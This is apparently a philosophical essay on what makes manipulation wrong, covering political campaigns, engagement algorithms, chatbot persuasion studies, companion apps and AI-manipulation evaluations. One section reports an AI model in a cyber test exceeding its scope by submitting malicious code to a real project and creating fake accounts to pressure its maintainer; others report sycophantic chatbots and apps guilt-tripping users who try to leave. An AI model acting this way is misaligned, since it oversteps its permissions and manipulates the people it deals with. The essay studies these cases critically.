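Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that probably won't change any particular person's behaviour but noticeably changes what a group does. They don't think it gravely wrongs the individuals it sways, because a manipulator who is unlikely to succeed shows less disrespect. Suppose a campaign messages 100 voters, expecting to sway one, and sways Ann. The other 99 have only slight complaints. Benn and Lazar think that success alone can't make a wrong much more serious, so Ann's complaint can't be much more serious than theirs. It must therefore be weaker than that of someone the campaign was almost certain to sway.

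Success may matter more than that. A fraudster who emails a fake invoice to 10,000 people, nearly sure that one of them will pay, seems to wrong the woman who pays about as much as if he had picked her out. But even if Ann has a serious complaint, that doesn't explain why Adams's supporters have one.

Small influences from many sources can also add up. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) recalls the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's worry that a world full of advertising makes people value private purchases too much and public goods too little. No single advertisement does this. Noggle suggests that a world full of nudges might likewise change what people want, even if each nudge is harmless. If so, nobody has done all the damage, and it is hard to say who is responsible for it.

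### Unequal power over a shared decision

Adams's supporters could complain that a few people in Brook's campaign had far more say over the result than they did. Christiano's theory of democracy in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2021) supports this complaint. He thinks democracy rests on political equality, which roughly requires people to have equal shares of effective power over their society. Besides equal votes, people need to be able to work out which policies serve their interests and the common good, and to get their own views heard. Christiano calls these abilities informational power, and he thinks better-off people tend to have more of both.

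He illustrates this with a simple model. Employers need to understand law and politics to run their firms, so they learn a lot about these subjects at work and from talking to each other. Employees who only follow orders learn much less. They are easier to sway with a frightening or misleading message, though they are no less intelligent, and employers are better able to pay for such messages.

Christiano uses the term "objective manipulation" for taking advantage of flaws in many people's reasoning, often with a low chance of success in each case. He restricts it to people who aren't responsible for being vulnerable. If people had every opportunity to avoid the manipulation and were reckless, he thinks it may still damage public debate but doesn't threaten equality. His remedies include better schools in poor areas, stronger unions and more say for workers in running their firms, which would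 give them a reason to learn about politics.

Gerrymandering suggests that unequal power can be wrong even when nobody's thinking is affected. Suppose Brook's party draws the electoral map and divides the million voters into five districts of 200,000. It puts 110,000 of its supporters in each of three districts and 83,000 in each of the other two. It then wins three of the five seats with 496,000 votes, without changing anyone's mind. People often call this manipulation, but Noggle thinks it may be better to compare it to a trap than to a trick. Either way, the other party's supporters can complain that Brook's party took more than its fair share of control.

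However, a billionaire who pays for a thousand honest advertisements also has much more influence than other people. (Republican political theorists would object to her power even if she never used it.) Christiano can say that manipulation is worse because it replaces other people's aims with hers. That seems right, but it is a complaint on behalf of the people she manipulates, so inequality isn't the whole explanation. Inequality also doesn't explain what is wrong when two campaigns with the same resources each mislead the same number of voters.

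### Manufactured consent

The winner of such a contest might still have a weaker claim to govern. Democratic governments get their authority at least partly from the consent of the governed, and manipulation can invalidate that consent. Noggle quotes the philosopher Assaf Sharon, who worries that the judgments of manipulated voters "express no independent will". If a government manipulates public opinion and then claims to be following it, the public hasn't really authorised what the government does.

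This could happen even if nobody intended it. In Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that maximising users' engagement results in "emergent" manipulation, which we can't trace to any individual's intentions. For example, a social media feed might steer thousands of people towards furious posts about an election because those posts keep them scrolling. In another chapter, Adam Pham, Alan Rubel and Clinton Castro connect emergent manipulation with political legitimacy. Benn and Lazar add that such feeds lead people to human manipulators, who are good at holding attention.

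It is hard to say how much manipulation makes a government illegitimate. Nearly every campaign misleads somebody, so if one manipulated vote were enough, hardly any government would be legitimate. Perhaps a winner loses her claim to office only if she would have lost without the manipulation. That rule counts against Brook, but under it a candidate who manipulated 100,000 people would keep her claim if she would have won anyway. We also seldom know how people would have voted without the manipulation.

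It may matter who manipulated the voters. If Brook's own campaign did it, her claim to office resembles Iago's claim to be Othello's lieutenant. If a foreign government did it without her knowledge, she is more like the surgeon who didn't know that Leo's mother had lied to him about the other donor. Voters might then have more reason to accept the result, at least until the next election.

The political scientist James Fishkin, whom Noggle also quotes, recommends more public deliberation: "The cure for Madison Avenue is a dose of Madison." Sharon doubts this will work, because people may bring opinions to the discussion that manipulators have already shaped, and the discussion gives manipulators another chance to influence them.

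### People who were never targeted

Manipulation can also reach people through those they rely on. Christiano points out that we constantly act on what other people know, as when a patient takes a medicine without reading the research on it. Suppose Ruth never uses social media but asks her brother which candidate will protect her pension. If a campaign has misled him, she will probably vote based on the same mistake. If she finds out that it misled him, she may stop believing him even when he is right.

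Benn and Lazar compare this loss of trust to suspecting that some of your fellow citizens are Cylons, the human-looking robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that someone else can reprogram. It would be hard to debate anything in good faith without knowing who the robots were. The suspicion does damage even if there are very few robots. Likewise, people may lose trust in each other because they *think* political manipulation works, whether or not it does.

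Awkwardly, this implies that a journalist who exaggerates the power of political advertising may do some of the same damage as the advertisers. An honest newspaper can also spread a false story, but it has a reason to correct the story when it learns the truth, whereas a manipulator has a reason to keep people believing it.

### Would it survive disclosure?

To apply any of these objections, we need to distinguish manipulative campaigning from the ordinary kind. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea hold that an influence is free of manipulation if and only if it meets two conditions:

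- *Suitable reasons.* The influencer offers reasons that he himself thinks support his claim. They needn't be decisive, or even good.
- *Testimonial honesty.* He intends to give true and relevant information, and he doesn't hide anything about his intentions that matters.

Suppose Brook's campaign texts the residents of a quiet suburb that burglaries there have risen by 40 per cent. This is true, since they rose from 10 to 14 last year. But the campaign manager knows that a rise of four burglaries could easily be chance. He is offering the rise as proof that the mayor has failed, though he doesn't believe it is, and leaving out the numbers that would show why. If he sincerely believed it and gave both numbers, then on this account he wouldn't be manipulating anyone, even if his reasoning was poor.

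Suppose a health service books a flu vaccination for everyone over 65 and lets them cancel. The officials think the vaccine is worth having, but the booking doesn't tell anyone why. Dowding and Oprea count silent arrangements like this as manipulative, though often only mildly. To judge how manipulative an arrangement is, they ask how embarrassed the influencer would be to disclose it fully and honestly, and how the people affected would react to that disclosure.

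The health service could write, "We have booked you in because people are more likely to come if they already have an appointment, and we think the vaccine will do you good." Few officials would be embarrassed by this explanation, and most patients probably wouldn't mind it. If the service put it in the letter, the booking would no longer be manipulative. (Singapore's government similarly writes to residents to tell them that the law treats them as organ donors.) Brook's campaign would have to write, "We chose this figure because it will frighten you, though it may mean nothing," and its message would then no longer work.

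Embarrassment isn't a very reliable guide, since a shameless campaign manager may not feel any. The reactions of the people affected seem to matter more, but those reactions will differ in a large population. Dowding and Oprea suggest that a mild or moderate nudge is acceptable in a country whose average citizen gives enough weight to welfare compared with autonomy. That may be a sensible way to choose a policy for everyone. But if 70 per cent of patients don't mind a silent booking, they still don't seem able to waive the objections of the other 30 per cent.

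### Chatbots that argue about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the chatbots moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the position they argued for. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

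Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which should slightly reassure people who worry about microtargeting. The chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to provide plenty of facts and evidence. But several changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
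|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o rather than the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Using a second model to select the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Instructing a Llama model to make facts up | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that people weren't persuaded by the falsehoods. The more persuasive chatbots made more claims of every kind, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. The researchers' checks rated 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate.

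Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited a chatbot to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up, so listeners can't be relied on to keep such errors from spreading to people like Ruth. However, the effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

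These numbers don't measure how many votes a chatbot could change. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on the scale still disagrees. The participants had also chosen to take part in a study, whereas a voter at home can close the window. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the closest evidence, a *Nature* study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That study also measured attitudes rather than votes, but Brook needed to change only 0.4 per cent of the votes.

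The experiments also don't show that the chatbots manipulated anyone. If a chatbot makes clear which side it is arguing for and gives people true and relevant facts, it isn't manipulating them on most of the accounts of manipulation, however many minds it changes. The method in the second row of the table looks more suspicious, because the second model selected replies by predicting how far they would change the person's opinion, not by checking whether they were true. A campaign manager who relied on this method would be using reasons as what Mills called "causal levers", even if most of the replies were accurate. To pass Dowding and Oprea's test, he would have to be willing to tell voters that the campaign sent them these replies because a program predicted they would be persuaded.

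The same method could both help and harm political equality. It made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so even a campaign with little money could use such a model. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the most capable models could decide which positions their models can be used to promote. These companies could then tilt an election even if every campaign had equal access to their models.

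## Is manipulation by a machine worse than manipulation by a person?

Voters can at least complain about a campaign manager who lets a program pick the most persuasive replies, but a program can also influence people in a way that nobody planned. Suppose an engineer wants more of the 100,000 users of a neighbourhood app to open it in the evening. He sets up a program that writes three messages, sends each one to 1,000 users and counts how many open the app. He never reads any of the messages it writes. "There are four new posts near you" brings in 40 people, "See what your neighbours are up to" brings in 55, and "People on your street are worried" brings in 90. The program then sends the message about worried people to the other 97,000 users. About 8,730 of them open the app, 4,850 more than the message about new posts would have brought in. One of them, Nina, checks that her door is locked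 before she looks, and finds that a couple at number 12 have lost their cat. The next evening the program tries three new messages.

Many people would call this manipulation. But the engineer didn't mean to frighten anyone, and the program doesn't seem to mean anything at all.

### Can a program manipulate anyone?

One answer is that manipulation requires no intention. Amanda and Noel Sharkey take this view of deception, according to Sven Nyholm's chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's edited volume. On their view, a technology deceives people if it gives them false ideas, whether or not it can intend anything. The program would therefore have deceived Nina, who briefly had a false idea about her street. But a misprinted map would deceive a traveller in the same way, and nobody thinks that maps manipulate people.

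The opposite answer is that only people manipulate, much as some say that guns don't kill people. Nyholm finds some truth in this. A self-driving car can drive somewhere by itself, but it can't act on moral reasons or take responsibility for ignoring them, so it seems unable to have a moral vice such as manipulativeness. But if only people can manipulate, apparently nobody manipulated Nina, because the engineer had no idea what the message would say.

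Nyholm prefers to say that technologies can treat people in a "manipulation-like" way, much as a robot can smile without feeling anything, and that they can belong to teams of people and machines that manipulate. The machines may perform most of the tasks, while people design them, monitor them and decide whether to keep using them. The team description fits the app well once somebody at the company has looked at the messages and left the program running. Until then, it is hard to say who in the team is manipulating Nina. And even if the message is manipulation-like, it may not resemble manipulation in the respect that makes manipulation wrong.

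In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and Eliot Michaelson defend an account of manipulation that doesn't require intention but still excludes some influences that bypass reason. In their example, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger resembling the ex-partner he used to drink with and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. On their account, a feature or behaviour manipulates people only if it tends to influence them in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why it is there. The stranger's face isn't there because of its effect on people like Daniel, but the message about worried people reached Nina because it had already drawn in other users.

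This may still count too many things as manipulation. A baby's cry gets parents out of bed before they have had time to think, and it is hard to ignore, probably because babies with such cries were more likely to survive. Pepp and colleagues could answer that the cry usually gives the parents a good reason to get up.

That answer depends heavily on the particular message. If a water main really had burst, "A water main has burst on your street" might bring in 300 people out of 1,000, and the program would keep it because it worked, just as it kept the one about worried people. But this message would give Nina a good reason to look. So on this account the program informs people with one message and manipulates them with the other, although it selects both in the same way. Klenk argues instead that newsfeed algorithms manipulate people because the algorithms don't intend their influence to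 reveal users' reasons. That would be equally true of both messages, and it also seems true of a satnav that tells a driver to turn left. Klenk could reply that a satnav's function is to get the driver where he wants to go, while a recommendation system's function may be to use up people's time.

Pepp and colleagues want a concept of manipulation that helps us prevent it and see who is responsible. They conclude that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms, whatever their engineers intend. One could accept this without deciding whether a program can manipulate. A company that sells cars with bad brakes is at fault for not testing them, even though brakes have no intentions. If the app's owners are at fault in the same way, their wrong was carelessness about how their product affects people's minds.

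### The model that made fake accounts

It is harder to say that a machine intends nothing when it can plan. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could break into computer systems. It asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most severe case that AISI (2026) describes, the model instead targeted a real software project, submitting malicious code and making fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

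If a person had done this, we would plainly call it manipulation. Fake accounts can give the false impression that several people want a change, which creates pressure to accept it. Nobody at the institute asked for the accounts, and they make sense only as a way of getting the code accepted. That purpose functions much like an intention, even if it isn't one.

It is less clear whether the model believed the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation. They found that, as in the original incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. Good reasons might have excused the model, as they would partly excuse a person who made the same mistake. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers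 asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

This makes the excuse look weak, but it doesn't show that the model felt contempt for anyone. People can also give the right answer when asked and ignore it when busy. Perhaps the model had a goal and treated the maintainer's judgment only as an obstacle to it. That would be close to what Kantians object to in human manipulators, who needn't feel contempt either. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that what an AI system does can show "quality of will", the thing Strawson thought we resent in each other, and that the system can therefore be blameworthy. Others will think that a system without feelings can't have an attitude to anyone, so it can't be disrespectful even if it does what a disrespectful person does.

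### The same words from a neighbour

To compare the wrongs, suppose Nina's neighbour Colin sends an email newsletter to 200 households. He too uses the subject line "People on your street are worried", because he knows frightened people will read on. Nina gets Colin's email on Monday and the app's message on Tuesday. Each time, she worries for ten minutes before finding out that the message is about a cat.

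If manipulation is wrong because it harms people, causes mistakes or damages autonomy, Colin's message on Monday and the program's on Tuesday were about equally bad for Nina. If the wrong lies in the manipulator's attitude, Colin's was worse, since he was content to frighten her and the program has no attitude to her. The possible-consent test is harder to apply. Neither message would have worked if Nina had known why she was getting it, but the test is about someone's plan for her, and nobody had a plan for her on Tuesday.

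Gibert, who thinks manipulation is wrong when it infringes some other right, would have to ask whose act infringed Nina's right not to be misled. A signpost turned round by the wind misleads walkers but doesn't wrong them. If the program is like the signpost, either the company wronged Nina by leaving the program unattended or nobody wronged her on Tuesday.

The program reaches far more people than Colin does. A salesman who talked to ten new customers every working day would need about 40 years to talk to 100,000. The program's reach makes the total harm much greater, but it doesn't give Nina a bigger complaint. A newspaper with a misleading headline could also reach just as many people.

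The program can also find out what works on Nina. By spring it may have recorded that she nearly always opens the app late on Fridays, when her daughter is still out, so it sends its most alarming messages then. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that online manipulation targets and exploits such weaknesses in people's decision-making. Colin might know about the daughter too. If Nina had told him as a friend, he would betray her by using what she said, and the program can't betray her in that way. But she would at least have chosen to tell him, whereas she probably doesn't know what the program has recorded.

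Colin also gets tired and embarrassed. Nina can tell him off in the corner shop, and he will mind, because he has to go on living near her. A teenager who nags for a phone may get bored or notice that his father looks miserable, but a program can send its three-hundredth message as easily as its first. Greenspan, who objects when a manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over someone's choice, could therefore find the app's terms less fair than Colin's. But the app is easier for Nina to escape than Colin is, because she can delete it.

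She couldn't leave so easily if she had become attached to the machine. Nyholm discusses robots that appear to love their users and may play on the users' emotions and needs. He thinks the most valuable relationships rest on mutual concern and respect, and that manipulative technology threatens the meaning people find in their lives. Kierkegaard's Johannes, a human seducer, could at least have come to love Cordelia. But a robot's owner may know that it only appears to love him, and then he has been misled much less than Cordelia was.

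Nina would also find it harder to get an answer from the app. Jongepier and Klenk point out that when a person manipulates us, we typically know who did it and roughly what to feel about it. People who discover online manipulation are more likely to feel confused or powerless, or to shrug it off as another scandal. In Shakespeare's play Emilia exposes Iago, but few users have someone to expose the manipulation for them. Colin can explain himself and apologise. The app's customer service staff can apologise, but they may not know why Nina got the message. This doesn't make the original fright a worse wrong, but the company may wrong her again if it gives her nobody who can answer her complaint.

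### Who is to blame?

The people behind the app become more blameworthy as they learn more. In January the engineer expects harmless messages, though he should have checked what the program was sending. By March, 400 users have complained. The managers have read the messages but leave the program on because the figures are good. They are now reckless, and the fact that a program chose the words does not excuse them.

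Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, has said that its creators knew it would "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk thinks that even here, anyone's intention is only tenuously connected to the influence on an individual user. That may be so, but factory owners who knowingly poison a river are to blame when a swimmer falls ill, even if they never had her in mind.

Sometimes the user is mainly to blame. If a man asks a chatbot for the message most likely to make his sister feel guilty, and sends it, he has manipulated her much as if he had written it himself. Nobody asked Claude Mythos 5 for fake accounts, but Anthropic and AISI could both bear some responsibility. Anthropic built the model, and AISI ran it with internet access and without the usual safeguards on its cyber abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive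 conditions to find out what they can do. AISI has since written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that we also have a pro tanto reason to blame the system itself, at least if it has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them. Blame lets people protest against a wrong even when the wrongdoer can't hear them, as when they protest against what long-dead slaveholders did. It also lets people show each other which rules they care about and decide whom to rely on in future. They can do all of this when a self-driving car puts speed before the safety of pedestrians. Altehenger and Menges don't think that blame can make a machine suffer as it deserves, since present systems probably feel nothing, and they doubt that such suffering would be valuable anyway.

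Blame could also improve a system's behaviour if the system could recognise blame and learn from it, but the neighbourhood program can't. If Nina opens the app to post a furious complaint about the message, the program counts her as one more person who opened the app, which makes it more likely to send similar messages. She would do better to complain to the company.

Blaming machines could let designers and companies off too lightly. Altehenger and Menges agree that this is sometimes a reason to blame only the people. But they note that there may be no blameworthy person, and that even when there is one, a victim may need support immediately, when that person isn't there. Victims can still be compensated in either case. Altehenger and Menges describe a proposal by the philosopher Christian List to back AI systems with insurance or other funds, from which the systems or their legal representatives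 could pay.

Experiments on wrongs other than manipulation suggest that the worry is serious. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, described humans and machines that broke or followed norms in driving, medicine and the military. Breaking a norm increased blame, but no more for humans than for machines. When people blamed one agent more, however, they blamed the other less. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022), in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, found that people saw AI as programmed, and therefore as not intending what it did. These findings are compatible, since people may blame a machine for breaking a rule without thinking that it meant to.

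How human the machine seems also affects who gets the blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports a study that used real cases such as racist photo tagging, and sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants tended to blame an AI more when its mind seemed more human, and when they had to divide the blame, they gave less of it to the company. If people judge manipulation in the same way, a company could escape some of the blame for a manipulative chatbot by giving it a name and a personality. The company may also want to do this to make the chatbot more appealing.

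## Which AI behaviours does each explanation condemn?

A company can make its chatbot sound hurt when a user wants to go to bed. Most people would probably dislike this, but what is wrong with it depends on why manipulation is wrong. The same is true of several other things that AI systems do or could do.

- *Flattery.* Marcus shows a chatbot the first chapter of his novel and asks what it thinks, plainly hoping for praise. The chapter is dull. The chatbot calls it gripping.
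- *The guilty goodbye.* Wanda tells her companion app that she is logging off, and it begs her not to leave it alone.
- *The frightening coach.* A health app tells Denise, who smokes, that she has a one in five chance of a heart attack in the next ten years. The true figure for her is one in 50. She gives up smoking.
- *One-sided arguments.* An energy company's assistant knows that Omar worries about money. It tells him, accurately, what a heat pump saves the average household, and leaves out that draughty houses like his save much less.
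- *The reminder.* Two apps send the message "You've been sitting for an hour. Time to stand up." One sends it for the sake of the user's health. The other sends it because an insurer pays for every user who meets a target.
- *Requested nagging.* Helen asks an assistant to pester her every evening until she has filed her tax return, and to make her feel bad about it.

The table shows whether each explanation gives us a reason to object to each behaviour. The last column concerns the attitude of the people who build and run the system, or of the system itself if it can have one.

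| Behaviour | Disrespect | Damaged autonomy | Harm | Induced mistakes | Unfair power | Bad attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Yes | If he acts on it | If it costs him something | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Guilty goodbye | Yes | A little | Usually a little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frightening coach | Yes | Yes, though she may gain some later | Not if it helps her | Yes | If she can't check or challenge it | Disputed |
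| One-sided arguments | If it poses as impartial | If he thinks it is impartial | If the pump is a bad buy | If he thinks he has heard both sides | If he depends on it | If it would have misled him had that worked better |
| Reminder for her health | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reminder for the insurer | If it hides the purpose | Hardly | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Requested nagging | No | No | Not if it helps her | Slightly | Not if she can stop it | No |

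### Goodbyes

Wanda's app has real counterparts. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said something like "I think I'll log off now", and collected 200 replies from each app. They classed 37.4 per cent of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps as emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, gave no such replies, so companion apps can evidently work without them. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and in some the chatbot role-played physically holding the user back.

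The researchers then built their own chatbot and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered each goodbye with one of six replies, and the person could then leave or carry on. In a survey, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
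|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The teaser about one more thing kept people talking by making them curious, while several of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. When the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, they found that three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

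If manipulation is wrong because of the harm it does, any one of these replies is hardly wrong. The teaser kept people about 80 seconds longer than an ordinary goodbye. Even if it worked every night for a year, which seems unlikely, it would take up about eight hours of Wanda's time. That is a real loss, but it doesn't explain what is objectionable about the first night. Wanda has said that she is going, and the app responds with a tactic to keep her there. Kleingeld's test is whether someone would stop if the other person said no, and here the "no" triggers the tactic.

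People who read the teaser rated it more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it didn't make them any more inclined to leave the app. They minded the pleading far more, though it kept users for only half as long as the teaser did. A company that judged its tactics by complaints would drop the pleading and keep the teaser. If manipulation is wrong because it is disrespectful, that would be a mistake, since the teaser works only while the user believes there is something worth hearing.

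Dependence can't easily explain all of this either. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that the teaser worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. People who have confided in an app for a year may be in its power, and may feel guilt that new users didn't, but the app can also mistreat someone who has only just started using it.

### Praise

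Flattery is common too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, the flattering models made people less inclined to act for others' benefit. Participants still rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

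We can't find out whether flattery harms people by asking them if they liked it. If Marcus gives up his job to finish the novel, the flattery has clearly harmed him. But if he just goes to bed happy and never shows the chapter to anyone, a welfarist would have to call the flattery a small kindness, while someone who thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad would still object.

Even if Marcus wanted praise, he asked for an opinion, and the praise pleases him only because he thinks it is one. If he had said he'd had a dreadful week and wanted to hear something nice about his chapter, he would have known how to take the answer, and hardly anyone would object. The same goes for Helen, whose request is much like Tonya's about the gym. Her entry in the table is "slightly" only because her assistant makes her feel worse than a late tax return deserves.

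### The frightened smoker

The coach is the hardest of the six cases for anyone who accepts more than one of the explanations. Denise believes something false, and the company decided for her what she should believe, but she may also live ten years longer. If nothing honest would have worked, a welfarist will approve, and a defender of autonomy might add that Denise is freer without the craving.

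That condition is harder to meet for an app than for a doctor with one short appointment, because the app talks to Denise every day. It can give her the true figure, see whether she cuts down, and try another honest approach next week if she doesn't, so there is little excuse for starting with the lie.

European law is surprisingly lenient in this kind of case. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must also materially distort people's behaviour or aim to, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part I*, the law firm CMS's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance from February 2025, says the ban does not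 cover, for example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking.

Yet according to the Bundesnetzagentur, the prohibitions aim to stop AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is very close to Kant's view. The law's purpose seems to come from one explanation and its test from another. There may be good reasons for that, since a ban on every disrespectful influence would be unworkable, but we can't infer from the smoking chatbot's legality whether it wrongs anyone. Unlike the legal test, *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) holds that a desirable goal doesn't remove the moral problem if the process bypasses reasoning or consent.

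### One reminder, two purposes

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They suggest that a reminder to stand up may support a user if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but may be exploitative manipulation if it mainly serves an insurer's requirements.

Both users read the same true sentence and get the same benefit, but the two apps will act differently when their purposes conflict. Suppose the user has just had a knee operation and ought to stay in her chair. An app designed to protect her health will stop sending the message once it has that information. The insurer's app will keep sending it, because she still counts towards the target. Before the operation, the insurer's app had done her no harm, but she was already relying on an app that would put the target before her health.

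That is mainly a complaint about power and attitude, and the app could remove much of it by honestly telling users, "Your insurer pays us when you stand up." Many users wouldn't mind and would stand up anyway.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that primarily serve the system or its designer, not the interests they would endorse on reflection. This fits Wanda's app very well. But Denise's coach serves Denise, so on this definition it doesn't manipulate her, however much it exaggerates. The insurer's reminder does serve someone else, but it is a doubtful case because a plain sentence about sitting hardly exploits anyone's thoughts or feelings.

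### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Researchers have to settle such questions before they can measure manipulation by AI systems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper distinguishes two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is harm to the person's deliberation, and the paper holds that manipulation always involves it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the result is bad for the person.

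They ran nine studies, covering three subjects in each of three countries. People gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. Then they either discussed the matter with the model for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards, and gave their view again. Both the conversations and the cards presented only one side. Afterwards the researchers asked people to act on their view, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

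Both versions of the model had a hidden goal. The researchers told one to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics. They told the other not to deceive anyone or make things up, and said nothing about tactics.

To measure how often the model manipulated, they had another AI model check its replies for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
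- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They did this only for the conversations about public policy. The version told to manipulate used at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies, and the other version did so in 8.8 per cent. To measure how well the influence worked, they compared each version with the cards.

| Subject | Compared with the cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
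|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more views and won more agreement to sign a petition | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more views and got more people to stake bonus money | Strengthened more people's existing leanings, with no other significant difference |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed more preferences; the other strengthened fewer leanings than the cards did | Reversed more preferences |

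On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often without changing significantly more minds. Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their views less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned others or cast doubt on their surroundings. But these are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

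Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some cases, they had given the model a hidden aim that would either harm or benefit the user. Scores from existing methods of detecting manipulation did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

### What each test would miss

The definition of manipulation that Akbulut and colleagues use assumes answers to disputed moral questions. If manipulation always does process harm, and this harm is pro tanto, then there is a moral reason against what Gibert's saleswoman does whenever she shows a customer the suits first, which Gibert would deny. The definition also makes disrespect for a person's deliberation bad regardless of the consequences, which a welfarist would deny. Neither point is an objection to the research, since the researchers had to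 choose some definition, but a company that adopts their test also adopts a good deal of moral theory.

A regulator that counts only harmful outcomes, as the AI Act more or less does, would allow Denise's coach because she is healthier. It would also allow the flattery if Marcus does nothing about his novel, and the insurer's reminder until somebody hurts her knee.

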